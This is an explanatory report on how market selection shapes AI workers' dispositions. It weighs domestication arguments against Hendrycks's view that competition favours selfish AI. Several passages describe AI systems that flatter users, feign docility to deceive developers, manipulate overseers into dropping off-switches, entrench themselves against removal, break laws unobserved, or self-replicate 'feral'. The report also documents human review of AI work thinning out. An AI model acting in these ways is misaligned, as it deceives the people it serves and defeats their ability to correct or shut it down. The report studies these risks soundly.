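# Market selection and the values of AI workers

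## How AI workers are bought, copied and replaced

Market selection is the process by which competition for customers determines which products, practices and firms last. Economists developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century to explain how ordinary companies behave. It now applies to artificial intelligence too, because companies pay for AI systems to write software, answer customers and do research, and they drop the systems that aren't worth the money. For example, a firm might run two AI agents (programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) on the same month of invoices, then keep one and cancel the other. The maker of the agent it kept receives the revenue and trains its next model to do more of what customers liked. Many other firms make similar comparisons, and the cycle repeats with each generation of models. Over time, the systems in use should come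 to share the traits that made earlier ones sell. Those traits might include obedience, honesty, productivity, skill at flattery or something closer to self-interest, and people who have thought about it disagree sharply over which.

An AI worker is an AI system that someone pays for, directly or through a subscription, to do tasks they might otherwise hire a person to do. Its dispositions are its stable tendencies in behaviour, such as obeying, deceiving or flattering. In this report, an AI worker's values are these dispositions, and the term makes no claim about inner experience. Compliance is the disposition to do what the buyer or the business operating the system asks, within the authority they have given it. A trait is under selection pressure when it tends to spread because people more often buy, copy or retain the systems that have it. This can happen even if nobody has the trait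 in mind. For example, if polite agents also happened to make fewer errors, politeness would spread along with accuracy.

A digital labour market is any arrangement in which people or firms buy such work. The most familiar kind is the subscription or metered account, where the buyer pays a developer for access to a model and then directs the model's work. Freelance platforms such as Upwork, which match human workers with clients, are another kind. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to appear early in markets like these, at first as go-betweens that search and negotiate, because there are too many possible partners for a person to sift through. AI agents may also hire one another. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, use the term "AI labour market" only for this arrangement, which they describe as emerging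 and study by simulation.

Customers already spend large sums on AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its amended prospectus of 2 November reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, 47% above the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue for all of 2025 was $4.59 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) adds that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to 30 September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. The figure for its rival OpenAI is less certain. A source told Reuters in October that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but OpenAI declined to comment.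 These figures cover more than spending on AI workers, since they include people who chat with a model about things they would never have paid a person to do.

### What selection needs

Selection needs variation among candidates, some form of inheritance, and unequal success that depends on the inherited traits. The economist Armen Alchian applied this idea to firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), matching heredity with imitation, mutation with innovation, and natural selection with positive profits. AI models arguably fit the scheme better than firms do.

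AI workers vary because developers train them on different data with different methods, and because customers modify them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that commercial developers let client firms "fine-tune" a model, meaning train it further on the firms' own data, and that anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it. But the market can select only among the models available. Alchian compared the market to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. If every developer trained its models to flatter, buyers who preferred bluntness would have no alternative, and flattery would persist.

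AI workers differ from firms most in inheritance. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and each exact copy of the file starts with the same dispositions. Successive generations of models are linked more loosely, through the data and methods that developers reuse and copy from each other. Shahidi and colleagues recount that after Google introduced Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report, OpenAI and Anthropic soon had their own versions. Hadfield and Koh add a feedback loop in which agents generate training data as they work, and that data improves later performance.

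Such imitation is clumsy, though. The firms Alchian describes copy whatever successful enterprises have in common, without knowing which feature caused the success. A developer whose model sells well is in much the same position, since the cause could be accuracy, tone, price or a good sales team. Its next model may keep a trait that did nothing for sales, or one that customers would dislike if they noticed it.

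Some AI models clearly succeed more than others. A model that sells well runs in more copies, and its revenue funds more of the next training run. Developers have little reason to keep a model that doesn't sell.

### Training, purchase and survival

Selection acts on AI workers in training, when customers buy, and through the survival of the firms that make them.

In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, the developer scores a model's attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. This selects among behaviours within a single model, using the score as a proxy for what the developer wants or believes customers want. Hadfield and Koh liken the score to an incomplete contract, because a developer can no more write a reward that covers every case than an employer can write down everything it expects of an employee.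 A system can therefore be a good optimiser while its developer remains unsure what it is optimising. Training that selects for one disposition can also change others that nobody scored. In an experiment Hadfield and Koh cite, Betley and colleagues trained a model to slip security flaws into code and found that it also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

Shahidi and colleagues call the demand for agents a derived demand, meaning that people use an agent for its result, such as a list of prices, not for the enjoyment of using it. Buyers want agents that are capable, know their preferences and act faithfully on them. To compare agents, they will use benchmarks (standardised tests, which developers can game), word of mouth and quite possibly the agents they already have, which could interview and test the candidates and so influence the choice of their own successors.

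Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) described cost-conscious customers turning to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to release cheaper models. The effect of a model's disposition is harder to detect in sales figures than the effect of its price. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, which the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed partly to customers' dislike of three Claude models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is one commentator's reading, and he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

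Charging for use probably gives customers more power. Anthropic earns most of its revenue this way, which it calls "pay-for-intelligence", so a customer can move work elsewhere one task at a time without waiting for a contract to end. But customers don't have equal influence. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic for users. What sells therefore depends, to a noticeable degree, on what a few very large companies like and what cloud marketplaces make easy to buy.

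Developers also have to survive. A developer that cannot cover its costs or persuade investors to cover them stops training models, and its training methods survive only if someone else copies them. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It raised $81.3 billion in its share offering. At this scale, a developer's survival depends heavily on what investors expect it to earn later.

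### Profit as the test of survival

Alchian began by objecting to the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Under uncertainty, any action has a spread of possible outcomes, so the goal of maximising profit gives a firm no way to choose between an option with a higher average and one with a narrower spread. He proposed looking at results instead. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever they intended.

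Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be moving in a few days. If the petrol stations were on another road, different travellers would keep going. The economist is predicting the make-up of the surviving group, which doesn't require any individual traveller or firm to adapt. Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953, when he used it to defend the assumption Alchian had attacked. He argued that if competition weeds out firms that behave unprofitably, economists may treat the remaining firms as if they maximised profit.

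The argument implies that AI developers' intentions matter less than one might hope. If buyers pay more for some trait other than honesty, the developers whose models have that trait, even by accident, will tend to grow, whether they care about honesty or only about money.

The strength of this tendency is disputed. Alchian himself thought luck played a large part. He cited a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when both players have won equally often. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long run of success is therefore weak evidence of merit unless we know how many competitors started, and a model that leads the market for a year may owe its lead to timing.

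*Market Competition and Selection*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2007), finds that the market selection argument holds in some economies and fails in others. Stephen Enke, an early advocate, had already limited it to firms in active competition, excluding isolated monopolies. In an earlier model by Blume and Easley, which firm is more profitable depends on prices, and prices depend on how capital is spread among the firms, so the ranking can change as some of them grow. The process may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Investors with mistaken expectations can also keep an unprofitable firm alive for as long as their own money lasts. This can happen with AI developers that are funded partly on investors' hopes of future profit.

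Hadfield and Koh observe that an agent's value to its buyer can depend on which agents other people have bought. One type might collaborate best with its own kind, while another does well by exploiting the first. In that case dispositions have no fixed market ranking, and what sells best depends on which agents are already in use.

Even where the argument holds completely, its conclusion is narrow, because profit is only what customers pay minus what the seller spends. A loss to someone outside the transaction affects neither amount unless a law, a lawsuit or an angry customer changes that, and a benefit to the customer counts only as far as the customer can perceive it. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan. Those payments counted as revenue whether or not the customers had harmed anyone.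 Predicting which firms will survive, as Alchian claimed to do, does not show that the survivors do anyone else any good.

### How AI workers differ from human ones

Employers select among human workers too, but nobody expects hiring to change human nature. Selection among AI workers is much faster and changes more of the worker's nature.

A firm that finds an excellent AI agent, unlike one that hires an excellent bookkeeper, can run a thousand copies the same afternoon if it can pay for the computing. Hadfield and Koh note that a firm can also copy an improvement to all its agents, and a flaw can spread the same way. Chiu and colleagues add that AI agents hold many jobs at once and learn skills quickly. Limited hours stop even the best human worker from taking every job, and when that limit loosened in their simulated market, work became concentrated among the agents with the best reputations.

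AI workers also have no wage floor. People have rent to pay, and many countries set a legal minimum wage, but the price of an AI worker can fall to the cost of running it, or lower while investors subsidise it. The Paypers reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models, told investors that usage rose as a result, and indicated that more cuts were possible.

Employers choose among people whose habits and loyalties formed elsewhere, and they spend heavily on supervision and incentives to get the conduct they want. AI developers shape a worker's dispositions directly. Hadfield and Koh write that most people dislike work, while a developer can, at least ostensibly, design an agent's reward so that it doesn't shirk. They are cautious about how far this control goes, and cite research that questions whether current models have stable and steerable preferences at all. Still, because the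 maker chooses deliberately, the process is closer to breeding dogs than to natural selection in the wild, and one argument about AI rests on that comparison with domestication.

Dismissing an AI worker also differs from dismissing a person, who takes their skills and temperament to the next employer. When a customer cancels an agent, the same model goes on working for everyone else. The model leaves the market when its developer stops serving it, perhaps because a successor is cheaper to run, and then every copy on the developer's servers stops at once, including those whose users were satisfied. Developers of open-weight models cannot withdraw them this way, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running the model.

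## The view that buyers select for obedience and usefulness

One view is that AI workers mostly come to have the traits buyers want. Buyers want workers that do what they ask and do it well, so they keep the obedient and useful ones, and developers make more like them. The economist Tyler Cowen gave a short version of this argument in *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a March 2026 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already defended a longer version, based on a comparison with animal breeding, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). Both versions apply even if developers aren't kind, as long as they want to sell and buyers don't want to pay for AI workers that cause trouble.

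### Pleasing the buyer

Cowen contrasts buying an AI model with a case from biology in which a preference spreads even though it is bad for the people who have it. Some women may prefer "cads", men who sleep around. The sons of cads may sleep around too, so these women can pass on more of their genes, and the preference survives. Cowen sees nothing comparable when people buy AI models. If he prefers an OpenAI model to one from DeepSeek, OpenAI earns more and produces more of whatever is selling. His choice may also influence other people, and it helps pay for the infrastructure around the model. If the model pleases him, he will buy the next version. In that sense, a model "reproduces" when its buyer is happy with it.

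A cad's genes spread whether or not the woman regrets the match, but a customer who regrets a subscription can cancel it. Most of the argument depends on this difference. As long as buyers can tell when a model serves them badly, a model that makes them worse off should lose customers to one that doesn't.

Cowen grants that the process also favours sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. He thinks both sycophancy and usefulness are already visible in AI models. This concedes more than his tone suggests, because if models spread by pleasing buyers, and users don't cancel subscriptions over flattery they enjoy, a flattering model can do as well as a useful one.

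Cowen worries more about military buyers. Armed forces may want models that are good at killing people, justly or not, and they will fund the ones that are. He also expects them to value obedience so highly that their models become extremely obedient. Relations between AI developers and the military were already poor when he wrote, and *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* (2026) records that a judge issued a preliminary injunction that same month in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. Obedience does not protect against bad orders, and Cowen thinks the real risk comes from evil or deeply mistaken people, not from the models' own tendencies. He still considers the pressures relatively benign and suggests that a larger consumer market could offset the military one. He leaves open whether the models that financial firms buy will come to resemble consumer or military ones.

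*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025), a plain-language essay about the article Boudry wrote with Friederich, is more optimistic about rival states. Boudry argues that a government may well want killer robots, but not ones that kill their makers, and that even a hostile government gains nothing from a system that ignores its programmers and pursues its own ends.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich were replying to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between companies and between armies amounts to natural selection and will make AI systems selfish. They agree that it amounts to natural selection, because AI models have variation, inheritance and unequal success, which are the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for it. But poodles meet these conditions too, and nobody thinks poodles have become ruthless. So meeting them can't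 be enough to predict selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich borrow an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to say what else matters. Godfrey-Smith places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space" with many dimensions instead of sorting processes into Darwinian and non-Darwinian ones. The dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly their success changes when their traits change a little, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Populations that do well on most of these dimensions are paradigm cases of evolution by natural selection, while marginal cases fall short on one or more. Empires, for instance, grow or shrink according to their strengths, but there is no clear moment when one empire gives birth to another. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but never mutate.

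Boudry and Friederich think AI development is some way from a standard case of natural selection. Companies borrow from each other's products, so lines of descent mix. A new model may be a large redesign, whereas living things mostly change in small steps. It is also unclear what would correspond to mutation, since computers rarely make copying errors and developers make many of the changes on purpose.

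Boudry and Friederich care most about the dimension of foresight. People influence both which variants of a model appear and which survive, and Boudry and Friederich think control over survival matters more. Even if the variants were random, someone who knew what they wanted could pick out the right ones. They call this kind of selection domestication, meaning that people choose, with some foresight, which variants reproduce. Biologists usually decide whether an animal is domesticated by asking who controls its breeding. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models qualify easily, because people decide which ones to build and release. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight variations.

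Natural selection produces selfish animals because an animal that protects itself and gathers resources tends to leave more offspring in almost any environment. Under domestication, an animal leaves more offspring if the breeder likes it. Breeders have killed dogs that attacked people, or prevented them from mating, and most breeds are now friendly. Developers could likewise favour docile, unaggressive AI systems that readily take direction. Boudry (2025) adds that when chatbots have encouraged suicide or urged a journalist to leave their spouse, companies have moved quickly to stop it. Some models have become so cautious that customers complain they are boring.

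Boudry and Friederich argue that domestication doesn't produce selfishness by default, but they say a domesticated system need not be safe. If an army selects AI systems for how well they destroy targets, those systems are domesticated, just as fighting dogs are. The traits that domestication produces depend on what the breeders want.

### Markets without a single breeder

One objection is that no single person is breeding AI models. Many companies compete, and together they may produce something that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer with two older technologies, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, which Boudry and Friederich attribute to passengers' demand for safety, better engineering and regulation. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed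 to the airline's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition between operators would erode safety standards, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit generated.

They argue that competition need not erode safety, provided that customers want it, regulators insist on it and the law makes companies liable for harm. The nuclear example seems the weaker of the two as evidence about buyers. Boudry (2025) attributes the industry's rising standards mainly to public fear of radiation, and households don't generally compare reactors when they buy electricity. The example shows that a competitive industry can become safer under political pressure, which is encouraging, but not that buyers select the safer product.

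Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in ways nobody has thought of, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich reply that people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and that although they sometimes got a poisonous potato, their selection wasn't blind in the way that favours selfishness.

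Unlike a potato, an advanced AI system might understand how people were selecting it and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would try this, but point out that it would have to be selfish already, so the possibility can't explain how selfishness arose. For natural selection to be responsible, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and correcting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but as the two acknowledge, it is less useful to someone worried about deceptive AI in general, because an AI system could still deceive its makers with catastrophic results even if natural selection weren't to blame.

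Boudry and Friederich's largest concession is that selection would favour self-preservation and dominance if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. Such systems would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger, and they can't rule out that someone might arrange such a contest deliberately or release a system by mistake.

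Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), goes further and thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral. He expects a long contest without a permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. The essay replies to the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think the domestication view offers false comfort. They point out that farmers bred animals for traits like milk and fur, which have little to do with how controllable the animals are, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may well affect control. Boudry answers that chess programs have been getting better for decades and are no harder to control. This is not very convincing, because Boudry and Friederich themselves had described a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted, and noted that the program has no information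 about what it is or how people trained it. They expect companies to build systems that have this information.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that many people now do the selecting. A developer might select for docility, but a platform that uses its model could select for whatever keeps people scrolling, and a criminal could select for skill at attack. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders produced today's dogs and crops, and that a variety of breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. He accepts that selection for engagement could harm people, as tobacco companies did by designing cigarettes to be addictive, but he attributes such harm to human greed rather than evolution.

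He is probably right about that, but it makes the view much less reassuring, because people buy harmful products such as cigarettes in large numbers. Under domestication, an AI worker's dispositions depend on what buyers will pay for, so we need to know what that is.

### What employers pay for

Much of the demand for AI workers comes from firms, which care what an AI agent costs but may not care whether it is pleasant company. To a firm, an AI worker is worth roughly the value of its output, minus the cost of supervision (checking and correcting its work) and the expected loss (the probability that something goes wrong multiplied by how much it would cost).

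Firms have a reason to want compliance even if they don't value it for its own sake. If an agent follows instructions 99 times out of 100 but nobody can tell which time it won't, someone has to check all 100 jobs. An agent that reliably does what it is told, or that admits when it couldn't, saves most of that labour. Buyers should therefore also prefer agents that are honest with them.

Economists have studied the human version of this. Bowles, Gintis and Osborne, in *Incentive-Enhancing Preferences* (2001), start from the fact that an employer can write hours into a contract but not effort, because nobody can verify effort. The employer watches imperfectly and dismisses the workers it catches shirking. They write the value of a job to a worker as:

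*v* = (*u* − *rz*) / (*r* + *t*) + *z*

Here *u* is what the worker gets out of the job in each period, after allowing for the unpleasantness of effort. The worker discounts the future at rate *r*, and *t* is the probability of dismissal, which falls as effort rises. The value of the worker's fallback after losing the job, such as unemployment benefits and the chance of other work, is *z*. A worker with a good job tries harder to keep it because *v* is further above *z*, which means the worker has more to lose.

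Bowles and colleagues call a preference "incentive-enhancing" if it makes someone work harder at any given wage. Patience does this, because a patient person discounts the future less (a lower *r*) and cares more about still having the job next year. Fatalism has the opposite effect, because a fatalist doubts that effort makes much difference to the chance of being fired (*t*). Shame about being unemployed makes people work harder because it makes losing the job worse (a lower *z*). If employers can tell who has incentive-enhancing preferences, they will pay those people more, even though the preferences are not skills and produce nothing directly.

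The preferences that employers reward don't have to be good for the worker. Bowles and colleagues observe that many people would object to schools teaching children to be ashamed of claiming unemployment benefits, even though the lesson might make the children more valuable employees. They also mention evidence that agreeing with Machiavelli raises people's earnings.

Since AI workers have no rent to pay, most of this system of wages and threats doesn't apply to them. But employers used it to get careful work without having to supervise it, and buyers of AI want that too.

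### Evidence from human workers

There is reasonable evidence that employers care about more than skill. Bowles and Gintis (2002), in *Schooling in Capitalist America Revisited*, cite a survey in which 3,000 American employers rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, what mattered when they hired production or other non-supervisory workers. Attitude scored highest at 4.6, compared with 2.9 for years of schooling and 2.5 for the employer's own tests. In a British survey, personnel managers who reported a skill shortage were more likely to blame poor attitude, motivation or personality (62%) than a lack of technical skills (43%).

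Bowles and Gintis also collected 58 estimates of how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings. When researchers took test scores into account, the estimated effect fell by only 18% on average. The remaining 82% must come from something the tests didn't measure. Bowles and Gintis think that schools teach people to behave in ways employers like. But the remainder could have many other sources, and they admit that the traits employers seem to reward might be proxies for skills nobody measured.

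The most direct evidence about obedience comes from Richard Edwards's study of 240 workers in government offices around Boston, which his colleagues Bowles and Gintis describe in *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976). Edwards asked the workers to rate each other on sixteen pairs of traits, then compared the results with their supervisors' ratings. Supervisors favoured people who followed rules, were dependable and had absorbed the organisation's norms. Rule-following mattered most in the lowest jobs and absorbed norms mattered most in the highest. The result is suggestive, but the sample was small, and government offices are not run for profit, so the study may not show the effects of the profit motive.

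The evidence from wages is more mixed. Bowles and colleagues report Osborne's analysis of a British survey that had followed people since childhood. An outside investigator had rated the children's aggression at age 11 after long observation at school. Among men likely to end up in low-status jobs, those rated as more aggressive later earned about 9% less for each standard deviation of aggression. Among men likely to end up in high-status jobs, the more aggressive later earned 14.5% more. For women in high-status jobs, aggression was associated with earning 7.2% less. Employers seem to pay for whatever suits the job, and perhaps for whatever suits their prejudices about who should do it, rather than simply for docility.

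Olneck and Bills (1979), in *What Makes Sammy Run?*, were more sceptical. They had tenth-grade teachers' ratings and 1973 earnings for a group of men from Kalamazoo, Michigan. Bowles and Gintis had predicted that schools and employers would reward the same traits, and that these traits would explain much of why educated people earn more. Olneck and Bills found support for neither prediction. Teachers' ratings of "executive ability", which Olneck and Bills used as a measure of leadership, had a raw correlation of 0.24 with later earnings, compared with 0.14 for cooperativeness and 0.11 for dependability. Scores on a sixth-grade test of cognitive ability had a higher correlation with earnings, at 0.32.

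Olneck and Bills also point to a study of middle managers that Bowles and Gintis had overlooked. Originality, independence of thought and aggressiveness helped these managers win promotion, while cooperativeness and tact made no significant difference.

If AI workers follow the same pattern, buyers will want obedience most for routine work such as processing invoices. A firm that gives an agent a month-long project might pay more for initiative, including a willingness to carry on without asking permission. Compliance could still matter to that firm, since it wouldn't want the agent to exceed its authority, but an agent that keeps stopping to check would be expensive to supervise. How buyers will balance initiative against compliance is hard to predict and may differ between industries.

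### When the worse agent sells

In an example invented for this report, a firm is choosing between two AI agents to handle its customers' records. Agent A's work is worth 100 per job and agent B's is worth 115. Supervising either one costs 10 per job. A leaks a customer's records in 1% of jobs and B in 4%. Each leak causes a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss per job is 10 for A and 40 for B.

If the firm bears the whole loss, A is worth 100 − 10 − 10 = 80 and B is worth 115 − 10 − 40 = 65, so the firm buys A. The firm has a strong incentive to notice that B's extra output isn't worth the extra leaks.

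Now suppose that the firm bears only a fifth of the loss, perhaps because few customers can trace a leak back to it. The rest is an external harm, a loss that a transaction causes to someone who isn't party to it. A is now worth 100 − 10 − 2 = 88 to the firm, and B is worth 115 − 10 − 8 = 97. The firm buys B and gains 9 per job. Its customers lose an extra 24 per job, because their share of the expected loss rises from 8 to 32. Together, the firm and its customers are 15 worse off per job than if the firm had bought A.

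| Share of the loss the firm bears | Value of A to the firm | Value of B to the firm | The firm buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 65 | A |
| Half | 85 | 85 | Either |
| A fifth | 88 | 97 | B |
| None | 90 | 105 | B |

B produces 15 more per job than A and causes 30 more in expected losses, so the firm prefers B if it bears less than half of the losses and A if it bears more. If B were only slightly more productive than A, the firm would buy A even if it bore only a small part of the losses.

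The cost of supervision can sometimes lead the firm to choose the better agent. Suppose that B also ignored instructions, so that supervising it cost 25 instead of 10. Its advantage in output would then disappear, and the firm would choose A if it bore any of the loss. This is the best case for the view that buyers select for obedience, because a disobedient agent costs the buyer money directly, without any court or regulator getting involved. But if B obeyed the firm perfectly and was careless only with other people's data, the firm's preference for obedience would not protect its customers.

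Even a firm that bears the whole loss needs to know how often each agent causes one. It will still buy B if it believes B leaks records in fewer than 2.5% of jobs. It could easily believe that, because if it tries B on 20 jobs, there is a 44% chance that nothing goes wrong. Airlines had an advantage here, since crashes make the news and investigators look for the cause. A leak may not come to light for months, if ever, and by then the firm may have replaced the agent anyway.

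Selection for obedience benefits the public only to the extent that most of the money comes from buyers with decent aims, or that something other than the buyer's wishes limits what the model will do. Even a firm that bears every loss and understands its agent perfectly could want an obedient agent for fraud. The few per cent of revenue that Anthropic traced to customers who broke its usage policies gives a rough idea of how much such buyers might spend, though not everyone who breaks a policy means harm. A seller that refuses these buyers loses sales, and a model that refuses too readily may also annoy honest customers.

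## The view that competition favours self-serving AI

Boudry and Friederich were replying to a much more pessimistic paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In it, Hendrycks (2023) expects the most widespread AI systems to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at people's expense. This could happen even if nobody wanted it, because a system that a careful developer built to look after human interests would still lose ground if less scrupulous systems got more done for the firms that used them.

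### Hendrycks's story

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a story he calls speculative. AI agents gradually become cheaper and more capable, and companies use them for more and more of their work. Employees check the agents' work at first, but after months or years without a correction, the checks seem a waste of money and companies drop them. After an agent has spent a year writing good targeted advertisements from detailed instructions, its company realises it could simply ask for a new campaign based on what worked before. The agent needs more freedom to carry out such a vague request, so the company gives it access to a bank account, control over other agents and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to the ones that go ahead.

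Companies also give their agents different rules. Some tell them not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell them not to get caught. An agent with the looser rule can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and it does better whenever breaking the law unobserved is profitable. Other companies copy the more successful agents. Hendrycks expects the agents that spread this way to manipulate people, and to persuade their overseers that an easily accessible off-switch makes them less reliable. He expects some to embed themselves so deeply in power grids or financial systems that they are hard to remove. In his account, AI systems eventually design the next generation themselves, and what people want has little influence on the result.

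Hendrycks's argument starts from the claim, which Boudry and Friederich accept, that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Competition pushes firms and armies to let these systems make more decisions. Once the systems have that freedom, the ones that deceive people, gain influence or make themselves hard to replace spread furthest. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will be selfish, even if some developers manage to build ones that aren't.

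### What selection guarantees

Hendrycks needs very little for selection to act on AI systems. Any resemblance between one version and the next counts as inheritance, even if a developer trains the new model from scratch and only reuses the data. To show that the logic applies outside biology, he appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

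Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait a system has, *w* is the number of copies or successors it leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The first term is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second term covers changes between a system and its successors, for instance when a developer trains the trait out of the next version.

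The equation holds for any trait, including kindness, so we can't use it alone to predict which traits will spread. That depends on whether systems with the trait leave more copies and on what developers change as the systems spread. One of Hendrycks's own examples shows that selection can be harmless. Microsoft had large advantages in promoting its browser Internet Explorer, but people ran into errors and broken pages, came to think of it as slow and insecure, and stopped using it. Chrome spread instead, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same underlying technology. Users got roughly what they wanted. Hendrycks therefore needs a separate reason to think that selfish AI systems will leave more copies, and he offers the pressure to delegate as that reason.

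### Whether checking keeps up

An agent that asks for permission uses up its overseer's time. If an agent stops for approval 20 times a day and each approval takes three minutes, its overseer spends an hour a day on approvals, which is tolerable. But an employee with ten such agents would face ten hours of approvals a day, so the firm would have to hire more overseers, run fewer agents or let them carry on without asking. Letting them carry on is the cheapest option unless the agents make expensive mistakes, so buyers have a reason to pay for agents that act without asking.

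Software companies are the best place to see whether this happens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to use AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. The officer measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they go in. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

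The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by having AI review them too.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a person's written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
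| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Even the changes that people reviewed got less attention. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. After the first human review, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge than comparable unlabelled changes by the same developer. Towards the end of the study, the company began letting some changes through with only an AI tool's approval.

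This is close to the early part of Hendrycks's story, although the company relaxed its checks because reviewers were short of time, not only because nothing had gone wrong. It is much weaker evidence for the later part. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, though they warn that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or code that will be hard to maintain. They studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending. Without a rival company that kept up full human review for comparison, they couldn't show that cautious firms lose business.

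The same may happen in other fields. Kostakos (2026), in the opinion paper *Ignore the Writing*, predicts that AI will both write and review scientific papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which drew on 45 scientists' assessments of reviews of papers from the Nature journals, 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. But AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. A panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. A firm that adds a second AI reviewer may therefore get less independent judgment than it expects.

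Armies may face stronger pressure than firms. Hendrycks imagines leaders who expect a 10% chance of losing control if they give AI weapons more autonomy, and certain defeat if they don't. Comparing just these two outcomes, they should refuse only if they think losing control would be more than ten times as bad as losing the war. One would hope they think so, since losing control could kill everyone, but Hendrycks points out that people fighting a war often see defeat as the end of everything too.

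### What "selfish" covers

Hendrycks defines selfishness by behaviour, not motive. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat it, but the fluke intends no harm. Similarly, Hendrycks writes that an AI often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI systems as selfish when they help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand.

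With this definition, Hendrycks doesn't have to argue that AI systems have feelings or secret plans, but his conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. A spreadsheet that put bookkeepers out of work might be selfish in this sense, even though it has no intentions. Yet Hendrycks also writes that selfish AI systems will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", which is a claim about motive and doesn't follow from the definition. Parents who care for their children help their own genes to spread, and the care is still real. An AI worker might likewise sell well because it is reliably disposed to look after its users.

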